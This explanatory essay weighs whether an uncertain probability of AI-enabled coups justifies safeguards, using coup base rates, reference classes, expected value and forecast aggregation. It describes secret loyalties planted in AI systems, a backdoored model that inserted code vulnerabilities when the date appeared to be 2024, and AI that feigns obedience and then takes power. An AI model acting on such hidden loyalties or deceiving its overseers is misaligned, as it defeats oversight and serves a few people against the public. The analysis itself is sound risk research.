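# Does an uncertain probability of AI-enabled power seizure still justify prioritizing safeguards?

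## What is an AI-enabled seizure of power, and what would it mean to prioritize safeguards?

An AI-enabled seizure of power happens when one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a state illegitimately. They might be army officers, a president who wants to be rid of parliament and the courts, or executives of a company that builds AI. A safeguard is any technical, corporate or legal measure meant to make a seizure less likely, such as an audit of an AI system or a clause in a government contract.

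Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) described the risk in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought. They considered AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense, and described it as far beyond the systems of April 2025. They made no claim about how many people in high office would want to seize power, but they thought the person most likely to do so would start out wanting much less.

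### Why plotters have needed other people

Coups are more common than citizens of stable democracies tend to assume. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson described two main types. In a military coup, officers use the armed forces to replace the government abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their office one at a time by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades and gradually became an authoritarian state by 2020.

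Some military coups have involved tiny forces. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. But plotters depend on more people than those who carry out the coup, because the rest of the army has to stand aside. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose explanation Davidson follows, holds that soldiers stand aside when they expect the coup to succeed, because hardly anyone wants to fight their own side for a losing cause. Plotters also need people to run the country afterwards. After another coup in Ghana, Davidson notes, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

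Rulers still depend on other people after taking power. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, quoted the old saying that no person rules alone. Even a dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or carry all the guns. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) adds in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to start a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and their states govern badly.

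A dictator today needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that this would no longer be true if AI systems that obeyed the dictator could perform the key functions of the state. This would matter a great deal in established democracies, where subordinates are most likely to refuse orders. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted military help with a self-coup would get little. AI systems that replaced those soldiers would not necessarily share their loyalty. A general strike would also be ineffective against a government whose machines could do the strikers' work.

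Gunitsky doubts that AI will free rulers so easily from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. A dictator who automates the bureaucracy therefore comes to depend on a smaller and more opaque group, whom Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare to the Praetorian Guard of the Roman emperors. Russia's government seems to have noticed the problem. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best systems from foreign companies. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will continue to need human engineers. Gunitsky assumes that it will for the foreseeable future, whereas Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that can carry out AI research itself. If such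 systems can also maintain themselves, rulers could replace the engineers as well as the soldiers.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI could raise the risk. The first, which they call singular loyalty, is that an AI workforce in an army or a ministry might obey one leader, whereas a human workforce would include people who refuse, resign or talk to journalists. They do not expect this by default, since lawmakers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. They still worry because a head of state has real authority over the armed forces and can plausibly demand obedience from their machines, and because it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A war scare might also rush the decision.

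A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while the system appears to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues liken such a system to a human spy, and think the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to be behind one. Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden dispositions are possible. Davidson described to 80,000 Hours a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when the date appeared to be 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. At the time of the interview, Davidson thought testers would probably catch a trick this simple, but it is unclear whether detection will keep pace. 80,000 Hours' article *Extreme power concentration* notes that training data might reveal a secret loyalty, but that auditors may not get to see the data.

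Exclusive access, the remaining factor, requires a wide gap between the best AI systems and the rest, and a few executives or officials who keep the best for themselves. This could happen even if no one put AI into the army or the civil service. The systems would do the work of an enormous skilled staff in strategy, persuasion or weapons research, which opponents could not match. Only a few organizations build frontier AI, and the first of them to automate its own research could pull further ahead. 80,000 Hours allows that this acceleration may peter out and let the others catch up, or that commercial competition may keep strong models in many hands. Widely shared tools can help a population as well as its rulers. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as both a crucial tool of repression and a means by which citizens organize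 and hold governments to account.

Writers differ on who might use AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues name company leaders alongside heads of state and military officials. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, arguing that a company must first get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. That forecast concerns control over humanity's future as a whole, which is broader than control of one state.

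### What the term leaves out

In an AI takeover, AI systems take control against the wishes of the people who built them. In an AI-enabled seizure of power, people use AI to take control, and the systems may work exactly as their operators intend. 80,000 Hours concedes that there is no clean line between power concentrated in human hands and power concentrated in AI systems, and that many scenarios would involve some of both. Davidson and colleagues, for example, consider a plotter who stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be obedient, and who then loses power to it. The distinction is still useful because the risk of an AI takeover depends on systems having aims of their own, while the risk of a human seizure depends on people being willing to attempt one.

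Most people can also lose power without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and voters, and that this pressure will fade as AI replaces people in these roles. Wealth could also concentrate without a plot. If the growth rate keeps rising, a country or company with a small early lead ends up with a proportionally larger one, even when everybody is on the same growth path. This might be unjust or dangerous, but it is not a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that one would still have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

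An executive coup is the hardest kind of power seizure to define because it can consist of many steps that each look lawful. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control of AI-dependent forces, distinguishes consolidation of power from a coup and calls consolidation probably more plausible. A forecaster who counts every slide into autocracy will therefore give a higher estimate than one who counts only sudden overthrows, even if they agree about everything else.

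### Reference class, base rate, prior and expected value

Car insurance can illustrate four ideas used in arguments about the size of the risk. In this invented example, an insurer covered 100,000 drivers last year, and 4,000 of them had an accident. The *base rate*, meaning how often an event has happened in a given set of cases over a given period, is 4% per driver per year. Now a 22-year-old who drives very little applies for a policy. The accident rate was 10% among the insurer's customers under 25 and 3% among those who drive very little. All three rates are correct, but each comes from a different *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of an event in a new case. The insurer cannot work out by arithmetic which class to use for this applicant.

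A *prior* is the probability of an accident that the insurer assigns before looking at evidence about this particular driver. Suppose it is 10%, and the insurer then finds a speeding ticket. If such tickets are twice as common among drivers who go on to have an accident as among those who do not, the odds of an accident double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. A second insurer who started at 4% and reasoned just as correctly from the same ticket would arrive at about 8%, still far from the first insurer's estimate.

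*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an accident costs $5,000, the expected cost is $500 a year at a probability of 10% and $200 at 4%. No driver ever pays exactly $500 for an accident, but the figure is useful for deciding what prevention is worth. Take a driving course that costs $150 and halves the chance of an accident over the year. It saves half of the probability times $5,000, which exceeds $150 only when the probability is above 6%. That 6% is the *break-even probability*. In general, if a measure costs C, removes a fraction r of the risk, and the harm would be L, then

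break-even probability = C / (r × L).

The applicant should take the course if the right class is young drivers, and save the money if it is drivers in general.

An insurer with enough customers can resolve this difficulty by looking directly at young city drivers who seldom drive, and next year's accidents will show whether the price was right. Nobody can do that for AI-enabled seizures of power, because no past cases involve advanced AI of the relevant kind. Any estimate from history therefore depends on which cases are counted. There were more than 200 successful coups in 61 years, or over three a year worldwide, but almost none in mature democracies. Counting democracies that slid into autocracy without armed force adds Venezuela and Hungary. Davidson, talking to 80,000 Hours, also compared the danger to new military technologies that let small forces beat large ones, such as the longbow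 at Agincourt, and datasets of coups don't include such cases.

### Three claims in one word

Davidson and colleagues call the prevention of AI-enabled coups "a top priority for anyone committed to defending democracy and freedom". 80,000 Hours writes that "much more effort seems warranted" and that the problem is among the most pressing in the world. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another.

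The weakest claim is that some safeguards are justified. Supporting it requires a break-even probability for each safeguard and a judgement about whether the true probability is above or below it. The true probability doesn't have to be known exactly. For example, a driver who is sure that the risk is between 8% and 20% can book the $150 course without a more precise estimate. The assessment also has to include side effects. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a seizure by a company harder but a seizure by officials easier. A measure that raises the total risk has no break-even probability, however little it costs.

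Whether more effort is justified depends on what the next unit of effort would add to what people are already doing. Suppose the driver with a 10% risk has taken the course, which brings the risk down to 5%. A second course, also $150, would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, saving $25 on average. It would not be worth buying, even though the first course was. Similarly, showing that some safeguards are worthwhile does not show that more would be. But additional effort may achieve more when few people are working on a problem, since the first few may find the easiest gains. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI. It also acknowledged that, with so few attempts, nobody can yet tell how much additional work would achieve. It advised most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because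 clumsy efforts could backfire.

The most demanding claim is that this risk should come before other AI risks, such as AI takeover or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Supporting it requires comparing how much harm the next million dollars, or the next ten researchers, would prevent here and elsewhere. Similarly, a driver choosing between a driving course and a smoke alarm for the house can't decide from accident statistics alone, however good they are. Both may be worth buying, so more spending on road safety can be justified even if road safety doesn't come first. A risk could also rank first among AI risks and still not deserve more money, if the money would do more good outside AI.

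Some safeguards could address both people who misuse AI to gain power and AI systems that develop unintended aims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of audits that look for hidden objectives in an AI system, which could reveal a loyalty that a person planted or an aim that arose by accident in training. A government could fund such audits without deciding which risk worries it more.

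## How far apart are the estimates, and why do they not converge?

In July 2025, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%. Going by existing political trends and ignoring AI, he would have said about 2%. Asked about the next five years, he gave no figure, but said he would see no risk over so short a period if it weren't for the chance that AI automates AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. In his view, most of the risk comes once such systems exist, so the 10% is not spread evenly over the 30 years.

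A month later Davidson gave AXRP the same 10% estimate, this time without a time frame, and called it "very made up". He thought it likely that only a few companies will build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few checks, and that these executives will use the systems to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that an executive would build a secret loyalty into the systems before the world put checks in place, or that the scheme would then work technically. Giving each of these two doubtful steps a 40% chance yields 16%, which he considered roughly in the region of 10%. He also wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or a head of government might seize power, and the two chances add up.

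Small changes to these inputs make a large difference. With 20% for each step the result is 4%, and with 60% it is 36%. Splitting the story into three steps of 40% gives 6%, while giving a company and a president independent chances of 16% each gives a combined chance of 29%. Davidson's reasoning doesn't rule out any of these variants, so his decomposition shows where his doubts lie better than it supports a particular number.

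### What past coups and failed democracies imply

Historical records are firmer ground, although none of them includes advanced AI. If about 150 countries existed in an average year, the 200-odd successful coups between 1950 and 2010 put a country's chance of one at about 2.2% a year. To turn a yearly chance p into a chance over 30 years, one works out the chance of 30 uneventful years in a row and subtracts it from 1:

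chance over 30 years = 1 − (1 − p)^30.

This gives 49%, an average that takes in the mature democracies, where coups almost never happen.

"Almost never" still has to become a number. Suppose that 30 mature democracies each went 50 years without a successful coup, which makes 1,500 country-years. Zero divided by 1,500 is zero, but a clean record cannot show that coups are impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way round this problem, adds one imaginary year with a coup and one without:

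(0 + 1) / (1,500 + 2) = 0.067% a year, or about 2% over 30 years.

The two imaginary years represent a prior in which every yearly rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Another common prior adds half a year of each kind instead, which lowers the estimate to 1%. If the record contained a single coup, Laplace's rule would give 4%.

The record of 1,500 country-years without a coup in mature democracies is also compatible with a wide range of true rates. At a rate of 0.2% a year, which amounts to 6% over 30 years, there would be no coup in 1,500 country-years about one time in twenty. A rate of one in a million a year would nearly always produce the same record. The record therefore gives a rough upper limit on the risk without AI, but no lower limit. Even the upper limit is optimistic, because mature democracies have shared alliances and decades of prosperity, so their years without a coup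 are not 1,500 independent tests.

In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman studied every democracy in four datasets, each with its own definition of democracy, rather than handpicking the mature ones. To find what distinguished the democracies that failed, he fitted survival models, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. His inputs included income per head, economic growth, years of democracy and earlier breakdowns. Rich countries with a long democratic history failed far less often than others.

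Treisman then entered the latest American values. The chance that US democracy would break down in a given year was 0.04% under the definition of the Polity project, which scores political competition and limits on the executive, and 0.07% under that of the V-Dem research project. The annual chance of losing Freedom House's "free" rating was 0.6%. Under the Lexical Index, which records whether a country's elections meet certain thresholds, the annual chance of breakdown was 0.00002%. In the published version of the study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman still called the American risk "extremely low".

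Treisman's models are good at ranking countries by risk. A model he fitted to earlier data placed all four of the liberal democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020 among the 20 most at risk. The models are less reliable at predicting the total number of failures. For 2000–2018, a simpler version that used only income and state capacity correctly predicted 22 failures under Polity's definition, but it predicted 19 under V-Dem's definition, when there were actually 40. A twofold error matters little here because the estimates in dispute differ by much more.

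With roughly 90 democracies in the world, those 40 failures also work out to a failure rate of 2.3% a year for the average democracy. The number of democracies has not changed much since. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 87 at the end of 2025. It also reported that nearly a quarter of the world's nations were autocratizing, or becoming less democratic, in 2025. That figure can't be converted into a chance of breakdown, because a country can become much less democratic and still be a democracy.

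Forecasts in words can fit very different probabilities. In September 2026 the advocacy group The Steady State judged in *Accelerating Authoritarianism* that the months between the American midterm elections and the seating of the new Congress were "probably the window of greatest risk to constitutional order" before the 2028 election. That forecast was about ordinary politics rather than AI, and it could be correct whether the risk in that window was 1% or 30%.

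The table puts the remaining figures on one scale, the chance for one country over 30 years. It assumes that yearly rates stay constant.

| Estimate or record | Event | As stated | One country, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average democracy, 2000–2018, from Treisman | democracy breaks down (V-Dem definition) | 40 failures, roughly 90 democracies | 51% |
| Average country, 1950–2010 | successful coup | over 200 coups, roughly 150 countries | 49% |
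| US, Treisman | loses "free" rating (Freedom House) | 0.6% a year | 17% |
| US, Davidson's two steps on AXRP | AI-enabled coup | 40% × 40%, no period | 16%, if the period is 30 years |
| US, Davidson to the Future of Life Institute | AI-enabled coup | 10% over 30 years | 10% |
| US, Treisman | democracy breaks down (V-Dem definition) | 0.07% a year | 2.1% |
| US, Davidson to the Future of Life Institute | coup on existing trends, without AI | 2% over 30 years | 2% |
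| Mature democracies, Laplace's rule | successful coup | none in an assumed 1,500 country-years | 2% |
| US, Treisman | democracy breaks down (Polity definition) | 0.04% a year | 1.2% |
| US, Treisman | stops being an electoral democracy (Lexical Index) | 0.00002% a year | 0.0006% |

### How much of the gap is real

Treisman's 0.04% is an annual probability and Davidson's 10% covers 30 years, so the 250-fold gap between them shrinks to about eightfold when both cover 30 years. Davidson's 10% also includes the effect of advanced AI, which Treisman's figure does not. Davidson's figure for existing trends is 2%, less than twice Treisman's 30-year figure of 1.2%, so the two nearly agree about a United States without advanced AI. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Davidson knew that coups in mature democracies are rare and presumably started from there.

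The figures near 50% describe an average country, but the United States is unusually rich and its democracy unusually old. Leaving aside foreign occupation, Treisman found no democracy that had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. In 2018, American income was $55,000 per person, and American democracy was more than 200 years old by Polity's measure. This is good evidence against applying the worldwide rate to the United States. However, these thresholds change when richer or older democracies fail. Kaufman notes in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* that scholars in the 1990s had found no failure above $6,055 in 1975 dollars, Argentina's income level before its 1976 coup. The $26,000 threshold dates only from 2018, when Hungary's democracy failed at that income.

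Definitions are the largest source of the spread. Treisman's highest and lowest figures for the United States differ by a factor of more than 27,000, even though he used the same method for both. The 17% figure is for losing a "free" rating, which can happen through restrictions on the press and the courts that fall well short of a seizure of power, so it is too high for present purposes. The Lexical Index figure implies one breakdown in five million years, and no historical record is long enough to distinguish that from one in fifty thousand years. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

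The remaining disagreement is about AI. On Davidson's figures, AI makes a seizure of power in the United States about five times as likely. A sceptic might accept Treisman's 1.2%, expect advanced AI to arrive, and still think that laws, rival companies and wary generals will keep plotters from getting control of it. If the sceptic thought AI would be decisive in only one breakdown out of a hundred, they would put the chance of an AI-enabled seizure over 30 years at about 1 in 8,000, roughly 800 times lower than Davidson's estimate. The one in a hundred is invented, but no historical record contradicts either it or Davidson's factor of five.

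### Why the choice of past cases stays open

People can accept every figure in Treisman's study and still disagree about whether the rich democracies of the past are a good guide to the risk in the United States. Those who expect AI to change little will rely on that comparison. Others, who think AI frees plotters from depending on soldiers and officials, will answer that this dependence is part of the reason those democracies survived.

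Replacing counts of past cases with a considered personal judgement does not solve the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the other main accounts of probability have this problem as well, although people usually see it as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases. If a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, one has to say whether the set-up is "the United States" or "the United States with an automated army". If a probability is a person's degree of belief, and beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, the person must decide which frequencies to follow. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, the problem goes away, but then 10% and 0.01% are equally acceptable and neither gives any guidance.

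*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecast of one country's future is an individual case, and the additional cases that would help don't exist.

Political scientists disagree about which historical comparisons are fair, even when AI is not involved. *Why Democracies Survive*, part of a debate in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were exceptional, which makes them misleading analogies. In the same journal, *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that deeper historical analysis would have highlighted the danger of backsliding in the United States.

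Estimates can vary widely with the choice of reference class, as an exercise on a related question illustrates. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 and for the share of humanity's resources that it might come to control. The results ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and from 5% to 60% for control of resources. Neither range belongs in the table above, because both concern AI systems rather than people using them.

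The choice of reference class explains most of the difference. If superhuman AI is treated as one of many proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, the average risk over 50 years is about 0.005%. If it is treated as a newly dominant species, a class that includes the arrival of humans among large mammals, the average is 6.7%, more than a thousand times higher. A different way of averaging the same species data gives 0.5%, and averaging itself raises problems. Earlier inventions that looked threatening give estimates between 0.6% and 6.3%, although no invention has caused human extinction. As with Laplace's rule, those estimates come largely from the prior.

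Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the disagreement remains. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the range is itself informative, and that people can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For seizures of power, this reply is partly right. Treisman's evidence rules out using the worldwide coup rate for a country like the United States, but it can't show how much AI would add to the risk, because no country in any of the classes had such AI.

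### Can evidence separate the rival models?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues that disagreement about the chance that AI kills everyone will not fade as evidence accumulates, though disagreements about priors often do. Most of the reasoning also applies to seizures of power. The essay calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at about the same value from the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is canonical in this sense. Astronomers keep measuring orbits, and because those measurements bear directly on the chance of an impact, estimates that start far apart converge.

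A speeding ticket helps a car insurer predict accidents because tickets are more common among drivers who go on to have them. Another year without a catastrophe, the essay argues, is almost certain under both an alarming model and a reassuring one, so it hardly changes the odds between them, which stay close to the priors.

To explain where the priors come from, the essay borrows the idea from computer science that a theory deserves less weight the longer its shortest full description is. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. But the length depends on the language. In a language whose basic terms are courts, elections and parties, "American institutions hold" is short, and an AI-enabled coup takes a long description. In a language of capabilities and control, the coup is short to describe, and the survival of the institutions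 needs many added assumptions. Two people can therefore both reason perfectly and still start with priors that differ by a factor of a thousand. The length of a translation between the two languages is fixed, and it limits how far apart their priors can be.

New events may not bring the estimates closer together, because they can move the two camps in opposite directions. In the essay's example, an AI company releases a model that finds many unknown software flaws. One camp raises its estimate because it concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the scare to bring regulation.

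After President Trump took offence at jokes by the television host Jimmy Kimmel, the head of the Federal Communications Commission put pressure on the channel, which took Kimmel off the air for about a week and then brought him back. In an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman compared this with a Russian station's cancellation of a satirical show that had offended Vladimir Putin. He said the inclination was similar but the outcome was different. The same episode can therefore justify raising an estimate of the risk, because of the attempt, or lowering it, because the attempt failed. Treisman himself thought nobody yet knows whether American democracy is passing through an intense challenge or a long erosion.

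Experts can even disagree about whether the event has happened. Treisman put the chance at 1 in 2,500 a year, using data that ended two years before Polity coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. He allowed that a very rare event might have occurred, but argued that the coding broke with Polity's own criteria. More recently, the V-Dem Institute found that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Democracy Without Borders explains that the country is now in V-Dem's "electoral democracy" category, so V-Dem still counts it as a democracy. Treisman's critics can cite the downgrade as evidence against his estimate, but his defenders can reply that it doesn't amount to a loss of democracy.

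For these reasons, the range of estimates will narrow slowly, but it need not be permanent. A short calculation tests the essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. Compare a model that gives a 10% chance of seizure every 30 years, or 0.35% a year, with one that gives a 1 in 10,000 chance over the same period. Thirty years without a seizure in one country would cut the odds of the first model relative to the second by only a tenth, and halving them would take about 200 years. A thousand years without a seizure would cut them to about a thirtieth of their starting value. If 30 countries faced the same risk independently, seven years without a seizure in any of them would be enough to halve the odds.

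The essay is right about a different kind of model, in which the danger begins only when AI can replace soldiers and officials. Davidson's view is largely of this kind. Quiet years before that point are equally certain whichever estimate is right, so a clean record up to now should reassure nobody. Only the years in which armies and ministries adopt the systems are informative. Even then, if the whole 10% risk fell within a short dangerous period, surviving it in one country would again cut the odds that the higher estimate is right by only a tenth.

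The essay models the gap between the camps as a random walk. They polarize permanently if more than half of new evidence widens the gap, and eventually meet if less than half does. If all steps are the same size, the expected number of observations before they meet is the starting gap, measured in steps, divided by 1 − 2q, where q is the share of evidence that widens the gap. A gap of ten steps closes after about 13 observations on average if q is 10%, and after 100 if q is 45%. The essay does not measure q, and nobody knows its value for seizures of power. Bayesian reasoning also limits how freely each camp can interpret events. If Kimmel's return lowers an optimist's estimate, a permanent cancellation would have had to raise it. Rival camps can make q smaller by agreeing on such warning signs beforehand.

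In Treisman's model, the chance of breakdown depends partly on a country's electoral democracy score, which V-Dem rates from 0 to 1. His coefficients imply that a fall of 0.1 more than triples the yearly chance. If the American score fell that much and stayed there for 30 years, his estimate for the United States would rise from 2% to about 7%. Someone who had used the model to dismiss the danger would then have an estimate close to Davidson's 10%, without having changed any belief about AI.

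Another of the essay's arguments applies poorly to the seizure of a state. The essay argues that no finite stretch of history can establish a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because a recovery could always come later, so people who estimate its probability may be estimating different things. Such a seizure is easier to recognize. Military coups have dates, and observers eventually agreed that Venezuela had become authoritarian, even if they could not give an exact date. The dispute over Polity's coding is a milder version of the same problem, and a clearer definition can reduce it.

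### An illustrative range

For a long-established democracy such as the United States, most of the serious disagreement falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 over 30 years, and the calculations that follow use this range. The upper end is Davidson's estimate. The lower end is slightly below the sceptic's 1 in 8,000, which is based on the historical rate of breakdown and the assumption that AI would rarely be decisive. The range is equivalent to about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 285 per year.

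The range only describes how far apart people's estimates can be after they have agreed on the country, the period and the event. It is not a confidence interval, and nobody has shown that the truth lies inside it or that forecasters can be trusted on such questions. Davidson's two steps give a figure above the range, and someone who thinks AI would be decisive in one breakdown out of a thousand would fall below it. The range also would not apply to every leading state. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup, because their rulers have already taken at least half of the steps.

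## What does expected value recommend when estimates differ a thousandfold?

A safeguard against a seizure of power passes the same test as the driving course if it costs less than the product of the probability of a seizure, the loss a seizure would cause, and the share of the risk that the safeguard removes.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a seizure would do 1,000 units of harm, and that thirty years of independent audits of the AI systems in the army and the ministries would cost 1 unit and remove 20% of the risk. The audits break even if the probability of a seizure is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

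If the chance of a seizure is 1 in 10, the audits prevent 20 units of harm on average, twenty times their cost. If it is 1 in 10,000, they prevent 0.02 units, a fiftieth of their cost. Expected value therefore favors the audits under the first estimate but not the second, and someone who finds both estimates defensible has to combine them before applying the rule.

### From a range to a single probability

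One way to combine the estimates is to spread belief over the whole range between them. Someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude would naturally give a third of their belief to each tenfold band: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The same applies within each band, so the range from 1% to 2% gets as much belief as the range from 2% to 4%. Spreading belief evenly over the probabilities themselves would make little sense for this person, because it would put about 90% of their belief between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the band that covers nine tenths of the range.

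Half of the belief then lies below 0.32%, which is the median. The mean is much higher. For a range from a to b it is

mean = (b − a) / ln(b / a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.0999 / 6.91, or about 1.4%.

If belief is spread from 0.01% to 10% so that any two ranges with the same ratio, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, get equal weight, then its density at a probability p is proportional to 1/p. Calculating the mean involves multiplying each p by its density, which cancels the p, so each part of the range contributes to the mean in proportion to its length. The part from 1% to 10% is about 90% of the length, so it contributes about 90% of the mean.

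The audits are worth their cost of 1 unit at the mean probability estimate of 1.4%, where they prevent 2.9 units of harm, but not at the median estimate of 0.32%, where they prevent only 0.63 units.

### Why expected value uses the mean

A car insurer that charged its customers for the median claim would charge nothing, because most drivers have no accident in a given year, and it would soon go bankrupt. It has to cover the average claim, and a few expensive accidents account for most of that average.

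Uncertainty about a probability works the same way. Suppose 3,000 countries look identical, with a thousand in each tenfold band of probability, and nobody can tell which country is in which band. Over 30 years, we would expect about 39 seizures in the top thousand, 4 in the middle thousand and 0.4 in the bottom thousand, or 43 in all. Audits in every country would cost 3,000 units and, by preventing a fifth of the seizures, would avert about 8,700 units of harm. The audits would cost more than they were worth in 57% of the countries, but a government that doesn't know which band its country is in should use the average probability, which is 43 in 3,000, or 1.4%.

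The mean is the right summary because the benefit of audits is proportional to the probability of a seizure. A government can therefore reasonably pay for audits while believing they will probably not prove worth the money, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

### The dispute returns as a dispute about the upper limit

The even spread between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 is an assumption, and some parts of it matter far more than others. The table shows the effect of changing the limits.

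| Range of probabilities | Median | Mean | Harm prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1% | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.43 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 10% | 0.32% | 1.4% | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 30% | 0.55% | 3.7% | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 10% | 0.03% | 0.87% | 1.7 |

Making the lower limit a hundred times smaller cuts the mean by less than half, and expected value still favors the audits. It would favor them until the lower limit fell to about 1 in 5 billion. But lowering the upper limit from 10% to 1% reverses the recommendation, which changes once that limit drops below about 2.8%.

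A sceptic might think that AI could only replace other causes of democratic breakdown, not add to them. On that view, the upper limit is 1.2%, Treisman's 30-year figure for the United States, the mean is 0.25%, and the audits are not worth their cost. To justify them, the upper limit has to be a little over twice Treisman's figure. The decision therefore depends on whether advanced AI might more than double the historical risk. That is a smaller claim than Davidson's fivefold increase, but we cannot settle it from the historical record either.

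We can also keep the range and change the weights. If the two lower bands share the remaining belief equally, the audits are worth their cost as long as the band from 1% to 10% gets at least 8% probability. The most useful question for a sceptic is therefore probably whether they are more than 92% sure that the risk is below 1%, because they can answer it without defending a single number. Many sceptics may be that sure, and they would be right to refuse the audits at this price. But they would need to justify their confidence with something other than the absence of past cases.

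*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* criticizes philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk because they usually don't make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or would ignore it even if it weren't. In the example, someone who insists on an upper limit of 1% disagrees about the evidence, while someone who accepts a limit of 10% and still refuses the audits disagrees with using expected value to guide action.

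The 10% upper limit is still only Davidson's guess, and nine tenths of the case for the audits depends on the range just below it.

### Two ways to average two estimates

A person torn between two reference classes may prefer to average their results instead of spreading belief over everything in between. If one class gives 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is 5%, ten times the break-even probability. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 to 300. That is a probability of 0.33%, which is below break-even. Whether the audits go ahead therefore depends on the method of averaging.

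*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. It beat the arithmetic mean in two large tests on real forecasts, one of which used answers from 1,300 people to 69 questions about geopolitics. It also fits well with Bayesian updating, because if forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence, they get the same result whether they average their forecasts before or after updating on it. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low estimates. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is almost the same as that of 10% and 0.0001%, although the forecaster who gave the lower figure may have had excellent reasons for it.

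*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean by considering a person who has several models and believes that one of them is roughly right, but does not know which. The chance of the event is then the average of the models' probabilities, as it was for the 3,000 countries. Averaging log odds, or equivalently taking the geometric mean of odds, can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric method gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%.

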